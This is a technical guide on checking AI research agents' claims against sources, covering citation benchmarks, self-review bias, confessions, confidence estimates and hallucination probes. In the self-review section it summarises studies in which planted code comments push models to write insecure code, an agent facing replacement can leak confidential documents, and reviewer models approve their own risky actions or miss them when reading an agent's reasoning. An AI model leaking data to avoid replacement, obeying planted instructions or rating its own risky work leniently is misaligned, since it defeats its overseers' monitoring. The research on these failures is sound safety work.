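In *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the best system tested scored 64.6% for citation quality. Each task had about five citation criteria, which experts wrote and weighted by importance. These were mostly about whether the report cited the right primary sources, so the score isn't the share of claims that were supported. Without the weights, the best result was 76.0%. Perplexity built the benchmark and its own product came first, though it did so with all three judging models. Its overall score was 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, so scores from different judges aren't comparable.

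| Study | Systems | What the percentage measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 4 research agents | Cited statements that the page supports | 78–90% |
| Onweller and colleagues | 11 commercial models | Cited sentences that the page supports | 39–77% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 3 open-source systems | Sentences needing a citation that have adequate ones | 7–59% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Best of 7 systems | Weighted criteria for citing primary sources | 65% |

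Newer models have not clearly solved the problem of unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson report October 2026 figures from a Vectara test in which models summarise a document they are given. The latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

### Where the support gets lost

In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, one model summarises search results, another writes research notes, and an "orchestrator" writes or assembles the final report. To find the source of an error, a judging model compared each unsupported sentence in the report with what the orchestrator had received. If the orchestrator had copied the sentence and its citation faithfully, the judge moved back to the model that supplied them, and so on until it found the step that introduced the error.

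In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its input did not support. In the rest, it had enough information but dropped a citation, gave an incomplete set, or relied on notes that had no citation. An agent can often repair such citation errors without changing the claim, because the supporting source is still in its log. In TrajectoryKit's reports, by contrast, 95% of the errors were statements without support, often precise statistics that the cited source did not contain.

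In AI-Q, models that handled one document at a time made the fewest errors. Their extracts had errors 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries of several search results and 70.8% for research notes. Replacing the notes with the extracts raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% over 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6%. The standard errors were three to four points, so these gains could be partly due to chance. The exact error rates are also uncertain, because the judging model matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

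Zhan and colleagues sort failed citations into two kinds. If the cited source doesn't support a claim, their program searches everything else the agent retrieved. If another document supports the claim, the citation is wrong but the claim can stay. If none does, the agent has no evidence for it. Across six research agents, 7% to 21% of claims had the wrong citation and 10% to 15% had no support in anything the agent retrieved. The researchers chose 100 questions likely to cause errors, so rates on ordinary questions should be lower.

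### How a score can be wrong

Using only the highest-scoring passage fails when the evidence is spread across several. Suppose one page of the evaluation gives 50,000 trips a month before the trial and another gives 56,000 during it. Together they support a claim that trips rose 12%, but each page would score low because neither supports the claim alone. Before flagging a claim, the program should join the two or three highest-scoring passages and score them as one text, especially if the claim contains a total, a difference or a comparison.

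Small differences in wording can also reverse a claim's meaning. In an example from the *MiniCheck* paper, a speaker in a broadcast says that airlines will blame weather and labour problems and call both outside their control. Another speaker objects but then concedes the point about weather. A summary claimed that experts disagree with the airlines about both. The summary is right about labour but wrong about weather, and a scorer that notices only the general disagreement will accept it. Words such as "not", "only" and "some" cause the same problem. A developer can test a scorer by adding "not" to claims it has accepted and checking that their scores fall.

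A false claim can also score near 1 if its source contains the same error. *DREAM* (2026), which evaluates research agents, therefore measures factual correctness separately from citation support. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that agents repeatedly overlook conflicts between sources and rely on those they found early or that looked prominent.

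Taking the highest support score across several sources makes this worse, because one supporting page outweighs ten contradicting ones. An agent can also record the highest contradiction score among the pages it retrieved. If both scores are high, the agent should tell the user in its report that the sources disagree.

Agents sometimes write a claim first and look for a source afterwards. This can be legitimate, as when an agent recalls that the town has about 90,000 people (C5) and then finds the figure in a census table. But a search for pages that support a claim will often find one even if most pages contradict it, so the agent should search for the answer to a question, such as "What is the town's population?", rather than for its own sentence. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of adding citations during and after writing, which found a trade-off between how many claims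 get a citation and how many citations are correct.

Finally, an agent that rewrites a claim until it passes may end up with a claim that is still unsupported. If a scorer misses 33% of unsupported claims, and its mistakes on different wordings are independent, the probability that at least one of three unsupported wordings passes is $1 - 0.67^3$, or about 70%. In practice the mistakes overlap, so the probability will be lower, but each new attempt still adds some risk. An agent can also pass by making the claim vague. "Ridership changed during the trial" would score higher than C2 but give the user almost no information. Using a different scorer for the final check helps catch wordings that passed by chance, but catching vagueness requires comparing the claim with the user's question.

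### Whether the model used the source

A source can support a claim that the agent took from somewhere else. For example, an agent might read a 12% figure in a newspaper and cite an evaluation that also contains it. The citation is still useful because the user can verify the claim. It would mislead only if the agent also described the evaluation as the basis of its conclusion.

To test whether a claim depends on a source, the agent can remove the source from the model's input and generate the passage again. If the claim disappears, the model probably relied on the source. If it remains, the model may have drawn it from another document or from training. Outputs vary by chance, so the agent should compare several drafts generated with the source to several generated without it.

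ContextCite, which Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024, removes random selections of sentences from the input instead of rewriting the text. Each time, it measures the probability the model assigns to its original answer. It then fits a linear model to the results, which gives each sentence a weight for how much it raised that probability. Using many random selections helps when two sources contain the same fact, because removing either one alone changes little, but some selections leave out both.

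SelfCite, a training method from 2025, turns the idea into a score for a citation. Let $p(r \mid C)$ be the probability of the statement $r$ given the full input $C$, and let $E$ be the cited text. The score adds two parts:

$$\big[\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)\big] + \big[\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)\big]$$

The first bracket is large if removing the cited text makes the statement much less likely, which means the text was necessary. The second is close to zero or above if the statement is at least about as likely with the cited text alone, which means the text was sufficient. Suppose the statement's probability is 0.20 with the full input, 0.02 without the cited text and 0.18 with only the cited text. The first bracket is then 2.30 and the second is −0.11, so the citation scores about 2.20. SelfCite uses these scores to choose between possible citations and to train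 a model to cite better, without human labels.

These methods measure influence, which is different from support. The evaluation's phrase "coincided with" probably led the agent to write that free fares caused the rise. Removing the evaluation would make C3 much less likely, so the citation would score high on influence even though the evaluation doesn't support the claim. An agent should therefore never use a test of influence in place of a grounding score.

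Both methods also need the probability of a fixed text, which many commercial model services do not provide. An agent built on such a service must generate new drafts instead. This takes several extra model calls for each source, so it makes sense only for a few important claims about where a conclusion came from.

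## Asking the model to review its own text

The model that wrote an agent's claims is the most convenient one to score them, because it is already running and has already processed the sources. But models can be lenient when scoring their own work, and how lenient they are depends partly on how the agent's software requests the review.

### Four ways to arrange a review

A model receives a conversation as a series of turns, which the software labels as the user's or the model's. The software can ask the model to write a report and rate it in the same reply, or ask for the rating in a follow-up question. Either way, the report is in the model's own turn. The software can also start a new conversation, called a fresh context, and paste the report and the evidence into the user's turn. It can also send the same material to a different model.

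| Arrangement | What the reviewer sees | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Same reply | Everything the writer saw | A little more output |
| Follow-up question | The whole conversation, sometimes without the model's reasoning | One cheap call, because the provider can reuse stored computation |
| Fresh context | Only what the software passes on | One call that reads its input from scratch |
| Different model | Only what the software passes on | The same, at the other model's price |

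Reviewing a text in a fresh context need not cost much more than asking a follow-up question, because the reviewer has less to read. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) estimates that a working conversation often exceeds 50,000 tokens, while the finished piece typically has 5,000 or fewer. If a provider charged a tenth of the normal price for text it had already processed, rereading the conversation would cost about as much as reading the finished piece in a fresh context. Adding the evidence makes the fresh context more expensive, but the software can include only the relevant passages.

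A fresh reviewer can't check a claim without the right evidence, such as the log entries for C1 and, for C2, the passage about the three trial routes. The software should select this evidence, because an agent that missed the words "on the three trial routes" when writing C2 may leave them out again when quoting the source.

### The same work in different positions

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work in a fresh context and in formats that presented it as the model's own. If a model rated the work more favourably in those formats, they counted the difference as self-attribution bias.

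They used four main datasets of code and actions:

- **Code correctness:** Models wrote patches (changes to a program) for real software problems and rated how likely the patches were to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked.
- **Code risk:** The researchers planted comments in the code that told the model to write something insecure. They kept the patches that complied, and asked models to rate the risk or decide whether to approve the patch.
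- **Computer use:** Models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- **Leaks by email:** In a simulated company, an agent facing replacement could send confidential documents to outsiders. Models rated the risk of such actions.

When GPT-5 rated the correctness of its own code patches, its ratings separated working patches from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when asked in a follow-up question, and 0.89 when given in the same reply as the patch. The chance of ranking a random failing patch above a random working one was therefore about 1%, 8% and 11%, respectively. The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, whereas an equal rise in every rating would have left it unchanged.

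The other datasets showed larger changes. In one test, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the conversation presented the leak as the model's own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Every model showed the bias in some tests but not in others.

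In a fresh context, telling a model who wrote the work made little difference to its ratings. The average typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. Developers therefore need to move a report out of the model's own turn, but they don't need to disguise it as someone else's.

The bias was also strongest when the model had actually written the work. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on another model's work could therefore overestimate its accuracy, so thresholds should come from tests on the model's own output (see "Setting thresholds and calibrating the scores").

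Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before rating risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. The bias sometimes weakened after long reasoning, possibly because the work then looked less like the model's own.

Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple. They did not test long tasks with many turns, or conversations that the software had shortened to save space. The models had not produced the actions they rated in the 200 computer-use situations, and some may have noticed this. Only the code-correctness dataset had tests that determined which work was good, so the AUROC figures apply only to it. The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and the bias may be larger or smaller in current models.

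### Whether the bias affects factual claims

Khullar and colleagues studied mainly code and actions, so applying their AUROC figures to claims like those in the bus report would be a guess. They also ran some question-answering tests, in which the bias was weaker and less consistent across models. Khullar and colleagues expected this because the models were judging answers they had not written.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a closer test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked for a final answer. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also included advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, that agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or contained no answer.

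Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it could not see its first answer, but only 13.1% when it could. It never changed a visible answer when the advice contained no answer, the condition most like an agent rereading its own report. Seeing the answer also raised the probability Gemma assigned to it by 0.21, although this gave Gemma no new information about the city. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep visible answers. The tendency disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

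Gemma could still correct an obvious mistake, so it was not just copying. In a separate test with an easy question, the researchers replaced its correct first answer with a wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they showed its real answer.

Disagreement had the opposite effect. When the other model disagreed and Gemma's first answer was hidden, Gemma lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as the other model's stated accuracy justified. An agent that receives only the verdict "unsupported" might therefore abandon a sound claim. The reviewer should return the passage it based its verdict on so that the agent can check the objection.

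Song tested fresh-context review on whole pieces of text. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then searched for errors in one of four ways. The F1 scores below measure how well each method found the planted errors.

| Review | F1 | Factual errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context with only the text | 28.6% | 48% |
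| One review in the original conversation | 27.1% | 50% |
| Fresh context with the text and original instructions | 23.8% | 41% |
| Second review in the original conversation | 21.7% | 40% |

Reviewing in a fresh context clearly worked better than a second review in the original conversation, but its lead over a single review there was small enough to be due to chance. The study is also weak evidence for any ranking. Song excluded one of the three single-review runs because its records could not be verified, and the fresh context came first in only one run.

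All four methods missed at least half of the factual errors. The reviewers had no sources to compare with the text, so they could find only contradictions and mistakes the model was already able to recognize. Reviewing in a fresh context may remove a bias, but the reviewer still lacks the sources. If an agent has time for a second review, checking the claims against their sources is likely to find more errors than asking the same question again.

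### Preferring one's own answer

Self-attribution bias concerns how a model rates the same work in different positions. Self-preference is a model's tendency to choose its own text over someone else's. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as rating one's own text higher when human judges consider the texts equally good. The study found that models better at recognizing their own text preferred it more strongly.

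But a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model judging its own answers against a much weaker model's could correctly choose its own every time and still look biased. To separate bias from quality, researchers need questions with known answers.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), eleven models compared their own answers to maths problems, factual questions and programming tasks with those of seven other models. The answers had no labels showing which model wrote them. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because models can favour an answer for its position.

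When the strong models preferred their own answers, those answers were usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem that only one of the two models had solved, that answer was correct 97% of the time. Across the three kinds of task, models that answered more questions correctly also judged answers more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen still chose its own in 86% of cases in maths and 73% in factual questions. This is consistent with the earlier result because the other models seldom solved a problem that Qwen had missed. Reasoning before the verdict reduced this harmful preference, more so in maths than in factual questions.

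When an agent has to choose between its own sentence and another model's correction, it may reject the correction even when the correction is right, although a strong model's own sentence will often be better. Scoring each version separately against the evidence avoids a direct comparison.

A reviewer from another developer avoids self-preference, but models may also favour others in their family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated both effects after controlling for answer quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. Some models favoured others in their family, but Llama and Mistral models did not. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of judging models, cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, so a reviewer from another developer isn't necessarily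 independent.

If a reviewing model from another company is much weaker than the agent's own model, its accuracy matters more than its independence. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, missed most of the unsupported claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study of coding agents. A developer choosing between the agent's own model in a fresh context and a weaker model from another company should test both on the agent's reports.

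### Failing to correct one's own errors

The self-correction blind spot is a model's failure to fix an error in its own turn that it would fix in a user's. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured it by placing the same error in either turn and counting how often the model reached the right answer:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the model's turn})}{P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{error in the user's turn})}$$

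A blind spot of 0 means that the model recovers equally often whether the error is in the user's turn or its own, and 1 means that it never recovers from the error in its own turn. On trivial questions, such as which letter follows A, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 42.7% when it was in its own. Its blind spot was therefore about 57% ($1 - 0.427/0.997$).

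Tsui used these trivial questions and two sets of maths problems to test 14 open-weight models that had no special training in reasoning. The average blind spot was 64.5%. The models could often fix the same error when it appeared in the user's turn, so they must have had the knowledge to correct it.

The blind spot likely comes from training data that contains finished answers but few examples of a writer noticing and fixing a mistake. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few did slightly better with errors in their own turn.

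Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too, so an agent built on one may have little trouble with this blind spot but still rate its own work too generously. Tsui counted corrected answers, while Khullar and colleagues compared ratings.

The 64.5% average comes from planted errors, which were often easy to fix. Tsui also collected factual errors that two small models had made themselves and put those errors in the user's turn. Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 5% of its 76 errors, and Llama 3.1 8B about 11% of its 130. The models may not have known the right answers to most of the rest, in which case moving the text to the user's turn can't help.

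*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey of earlier research, found that self-correction works in tasks where the model has reliable external feedback. For an agent, that feedback includes its log, its test results and the text of its sources. For example, a model that doesn't know the town's population can check C5 against a census table, but it can't correct C5 just by rereading it.

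### Showing the evidence before the explanation

An agent writes its explanation of a claim to justify that claim, so reading the explanation first may influence how a reviewer interprets the evidence. Suppose an agent claims that free fares caused a rise in bus ridership, and cites an evaluation that says the rise "coincided with" free fares. If the agent explains that the evaluation ruled out other causes, a reviewer that has just read this explanation may take "coincided with" to mean "caused". A reviewer that sees only the claim and the cited passage has less reason to make that mistake.

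In 2026, Anthropic assessed several incidents involving its models. In one, a reviewer flagged about 1% of an agent's actions when it also read the agent's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not. In another incident, though, the reasoning exposed the problem.

Reviewing in two steps can preserve both benefits. The software first gives the reviewer the claim and the evidence, and records the reviewer's verdict. It then supplies the explanation and asks whether it reveals a new problem or points to evidence the reviewer has not seen. An admission such as "I'll assume there is a university study" would justify a new flag for C4. After reading the statement that the evaluation ruled out other causes, the reviewer would search the evaluation for a passage that supports it. If there is none, the flag on C3 stays.

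The explanation can therefore add a flag, but only evidence can remove one. This rule prevents a fluent explanation from being accepted in place of missing evidence, but it requires an extra call for some claims and may keep a few false flags when the evidence is hard to find.

### Confessions

A follow-up question works differently if the developer has trained the model to answer it honestly. OpenAI described one such method, called confessions, in December 2025. The model answers, then writes a separate report on what it did wrong. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), OpenAI kept the reward for an honest confession separate from the reward for the task. If admitting a fault lowered the task reward, training would encourage the model to hide it.

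The trained models seldom left misbehaviour out of their confessions, so the method had a low false-negative rate. A confession could also reveal problems that a check of the finished report would miss. In its confession, the bus agent might report that it had opened only 12 pages, recalled the population figure from training, and left out a failed search.

A model can confess only to faults it recognizes. If it reads "coincided with" as "caused", it may honestly report that the evaluation supports C3. A confession also requires the model to judge work in its own turn, and Khullar and colleagues list confessions among the methods that imply authorship this way. Training for honesty may counteract the resulting leniency, but they did not test that. An agent should therefore treat a confession as a source of extra flags and check the claims it doesn't mention as usual.

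*Split Personality Training* raises the concern that confession training could in theory make the model worse at its main task, because it changes the same parameters the model uses for that task. The paper's alternative puts the honest reviewer in a small set of additional parameters, which the software switches on only for the review. Training the reviewer then can't change how the model does its main task, but this method requires the developer to be able to modify the model.

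Models can also report faults they didn't commit. In *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, Llama 3.3 70B reported inventing citations on 8 of 40 questions, although it had not been trained to invent them. Two Qwen models did so on 1 of 40 questions each. Some of these reports may have been accurate, since models also invent citations without special training. But Llama reported three other habits it had not been trained to show, including self-promotion, about as often, which suggests that it reports faults too readily. The study did not test OpenAI's method.

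A confession is also a set of claims, so the agent should check it against the log before changing its report. The bus agent might confess that it never opened the evaluation, although the log shows that it opened 12 pages. Replacing C1 with "I did not read the evaluation" would then replace one false statement with another, and saving the confession as a note could carry the mistake into later tasks (see "Acting on a flagged claim and keeping it out of memory").

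## Checking claims that have no source

The agent cites no source for C5, "the town has about 90,000 people", and its log contains nothing about the population, so it has no passage to compare the claim with. It can look up the figure or estimate how likely the model is to have recalled it correctly. An estimate adds no evidence, but it can help the agent decide which claims to look up first when a long report contains dozens without sources.

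### How often models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which models answer factual questions from memory and may decline to answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version that this testing firm now runs has 3,000 questions. The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as

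$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it answered half wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. It doesn't mean that half of all the model's answers were wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

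To decide how far to trust an answer, a developer also needs to know how often the model was right. The firm publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The missing figures in this table follow from that score. The last column excludes partial answers.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right when it answered |
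|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | About 57% | 79% | 12% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |

Fable 5.2 guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer, but it can answer so many that its answers are more reliable than those of Opus 5.5. The two Gemini models give even more reliable answers but leave far more questions unanswered. An agent's own model may also behave differently at another setting. For example, Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

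These questions are harder than most of the facts in a report on bus fares. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that models had largely solved when it made version 1.1, so rates from before October 2026 are not comparable with later ones. Developers' own figures are not comparable with these rates either. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for that model at maximum effort, so it and OpenAI must be counting different things.

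How much a model guesses depends only partly on how much it knows. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama declined more often and made up an answer for 30.0% of the subjects, while Gemma made one up for 58.7%. But declining makes a model less useful, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions.

### Looking the claim up

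For C5, the agent can search for the town's population. If a census table gives 91,300, the agent adds the citation. If the table gives 74,000, the agent corrects the sentence. It should also check that the figure is for the town itself, because a page about the surrounding district could contain "90,000" and seem to confirm the claim.

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured how much searching helps. They asked models questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding, asked two follow-up questions after each, and told the models to cite sources for factual claims. A judging program then opened the cited sources and checked whether they existed and contained what the model had attributed to them. For coding, the program instead looked for invented packages and functions, and counted the whole response as bad if it found one. The table gives the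 share of bad claims or, for coding, of bad responses.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | With search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

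Search helped both models on average. It seems to have hurt GPT-5.2 slightly on legal cases and Opus 4.5 on coding, but differences of two or three points could be due to chance in samples of this size. Both models are about a year old, and newer ones may search better.

Search helped the models cite real sources much more than it helped them report those sources accurately. On research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the claims still had content that the source didn't support. For GPT-5.2, the share with unsupported content was 51.6%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from a search result. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 tended to cite encyclopedic pages. Once an agent has looked up a source for C5, it must therefore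 score the claim against that page, as it does with C2.

Obscure facts, such as the population of a small town, need a search more than others do. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about real but little-known artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. Models tended to decline to answer about the made-up items and guess about the little-known ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some traces in the training data, enough for a model to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right.

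### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest estimate to obtain comes from the model itself. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described the standard method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model first answers a question. The software then gives it the question and the proposed answer, prompts it to classify the answer as true or false, and records the probability the model assigns to "true", called P(True). For C5, the question would be "What is the town's population?" and the proposed answer "about 90,000".

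Larger models in the study gave encouragingly accurate values of P(True), and their estimates improved when they could see several of their own answers before judging one. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK) (the probability that "I know" the answer) before proposing an answer. These predictions were less reliable on new kinds of task, where they no longer matched how often the models were right.

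P(True) requires access to the model's token probabilities. Without that access, an agent can prompt the model for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Either way, the model is rating its own answer and may rate it too highly (see "Asking the model to review its own text").

The wording of a question also affects how often a model treats something made up as real. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six models about concepts that don't exist. The models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but wrongly said it existed only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it did. So for a claim that names an unfamiliar programme or organisation, an agent should ask the model whether the thing exists before asking whether the details are right.

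An agent on a long task can state its confidence after every step. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this confidence predicts a wrong final answer. Five open-weight models each attempted 646 difficult questions eight times, and most of the questions required long web searches. Confidence stated at the last step separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.85 (0.74 to 0.92 across models and question sets). Scores computed from token probabilities did worse.

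Halfway through the task, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. The main reason seems to be that agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, agents changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, and 8.5 times per run on average. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who later became an ambassador stated 70% confidence in a line of search that it dropped two steps later, so the figure had little to do with its final answer.

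Confidence at the last step was 15 points above its average over the first 70% of the run in successful runs, and 6 points below it in failed ones. Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their experiments, this worked better than interrupting a run.

Training may make an agent's earlier confidence estimates useful. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating, at each step, a probability that matched whether the task eventually succeeded. The reward was a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the stated probability is the true one. Reinforcement learning already runs each task several times, so it produces the necessary records of success and failure without extra runs. After training, a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. This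 doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who didn't train their models to state confidence. Only developers who can train the model can use this method.

Neither study tested claims like C5. Both concerned whether the agent would complete its task or answer the main question correctly, and by the last step a research agent has usually found evidence about that question. The bus agent never looked for the town's population, so its confidence in C5 at the end of the task comes from the same memory as at the start. It should ask itself how confident it is in each unsourced claim separately, rather than carry over its confidence in the whole report.

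### Comparing several answers

A model that doesn't know a fact will often answer differently when asked again. SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to check text without an outside source. It has the model answer the same prompt several times, with some randomness in word choice, and checks how well the new answers support each sentence of the original. In the simplest version, a claim's score is the share of new answers that fail to support it.

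Semantic entropy starts from the same kind of samples but measures how widely they are spread. A program groups answers that have the same meaning, so "about 90,000" and "some ninety thousand people" go together. If $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose the agent asks for the town's population ten times. Six answers say 90,000, three say 60,000 and one says 120,000. Then

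$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90$$

The entropy $H$ ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, when all ten differ. For numbers, it also depends on how close two answers must be to count as the same. A strict rule would put 90,000 and 91,000 in separate groups and raise the entropy, although either number would be close enough for this report.

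Entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the question and does not depend on which answer the agent wrote. With the 6–3–1 split, it is 0.90 whether the report says 90,000 or 120,000. The simple SelfCheckGPT score differs between the two, because four of the ten samples disagree with 90,000 and nine disagree with 120,000. To screen a claim already in a report, an agent therefore needs to compare the samples with the claim as well as with each other.

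Neither method can catch an error that the model repeats consistently. Suppose the town has 74,000 people, but most of the pages in the training data gave the district's 90,000 as the town's population. All ten answers would be 90,000. The entropy and the SelfCheckGPT score would both be 0, just as they would be if all ten answers were correct. Taking 100 samples instead of ten would not help. The agent can also create false agreement by asking in a conversation that already contains C5, since the model may copy it. It should ask in a fresh context without the claim.

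These methods take more computation than asking the model to state its confidence as a number, and they are not clearly better. Li and colleagues compared stated confidence with disagreement among eight complete runs, using two of their models. Semantic entropy, calculated from counts as above, had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84, while stated confidence ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Entropy did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that depend less on web searching. An agent would have to do its whole task eight times to use entropy this way. For C5 it needs only ten short answers to one question, which takes much less computation.

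Long answers are also harder to compare than short ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports that semantic entropy, tested on Llama 3.3 70B, had an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia questions but only 0.71 on names, dates and similar details in long answers. That is a good reason to turn each claim into a short question before sampling.

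### Using the model's internal signals

A model may carry signs of a guess that don't show in its words. As it writes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that turns one of these lists into a probability. For token $i$ with activations $\mathbf{h}_i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ come from training on examples that someone has labelled.

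Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented names, dates, citations and similar details. They had models write long, detailed answers, and used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to label each detail as supported or not. The training set contained about 25,000 answers. A detail's score is the highest score of any of its tokens, because only one may be wrong, such as the last two digits of a year. The probe uses activations that the model computes anyway, so it can score each detail as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

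On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 and caught 65% of the invented details at a false-flag rate of 10%. A version that also trained small additions to the model's layers had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 72% at the same rate, but such additions can change what the model writes unless the training penalises such changes.

Even the better version is not accurate enough to delete claims automatically. If 5% of the details were invented, only about 27% of the details it flagged would be invented ones. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a score went too high. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. An agent with a search tool can look up the flagged details instead of deleting them.

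The exact figures are uncertain because the labels contain errors. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted mistakes, the labelling method found 81% of the mistakes and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as mistakes.

The probes also target only some kinds of error. They might flag "90,000" in C5. They are less likely to flag C3, because "free fares" and "the rise" are both real and the mistake is in the word "caused". The researchers also did not train them to detect text that contradicts a source, which is the problem with C2.

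*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) later replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, on the view that a linear probe misses some patterns in the activations. It also automated the choice of layer. The paper reports significantly better detection than linear probes and shorter training.

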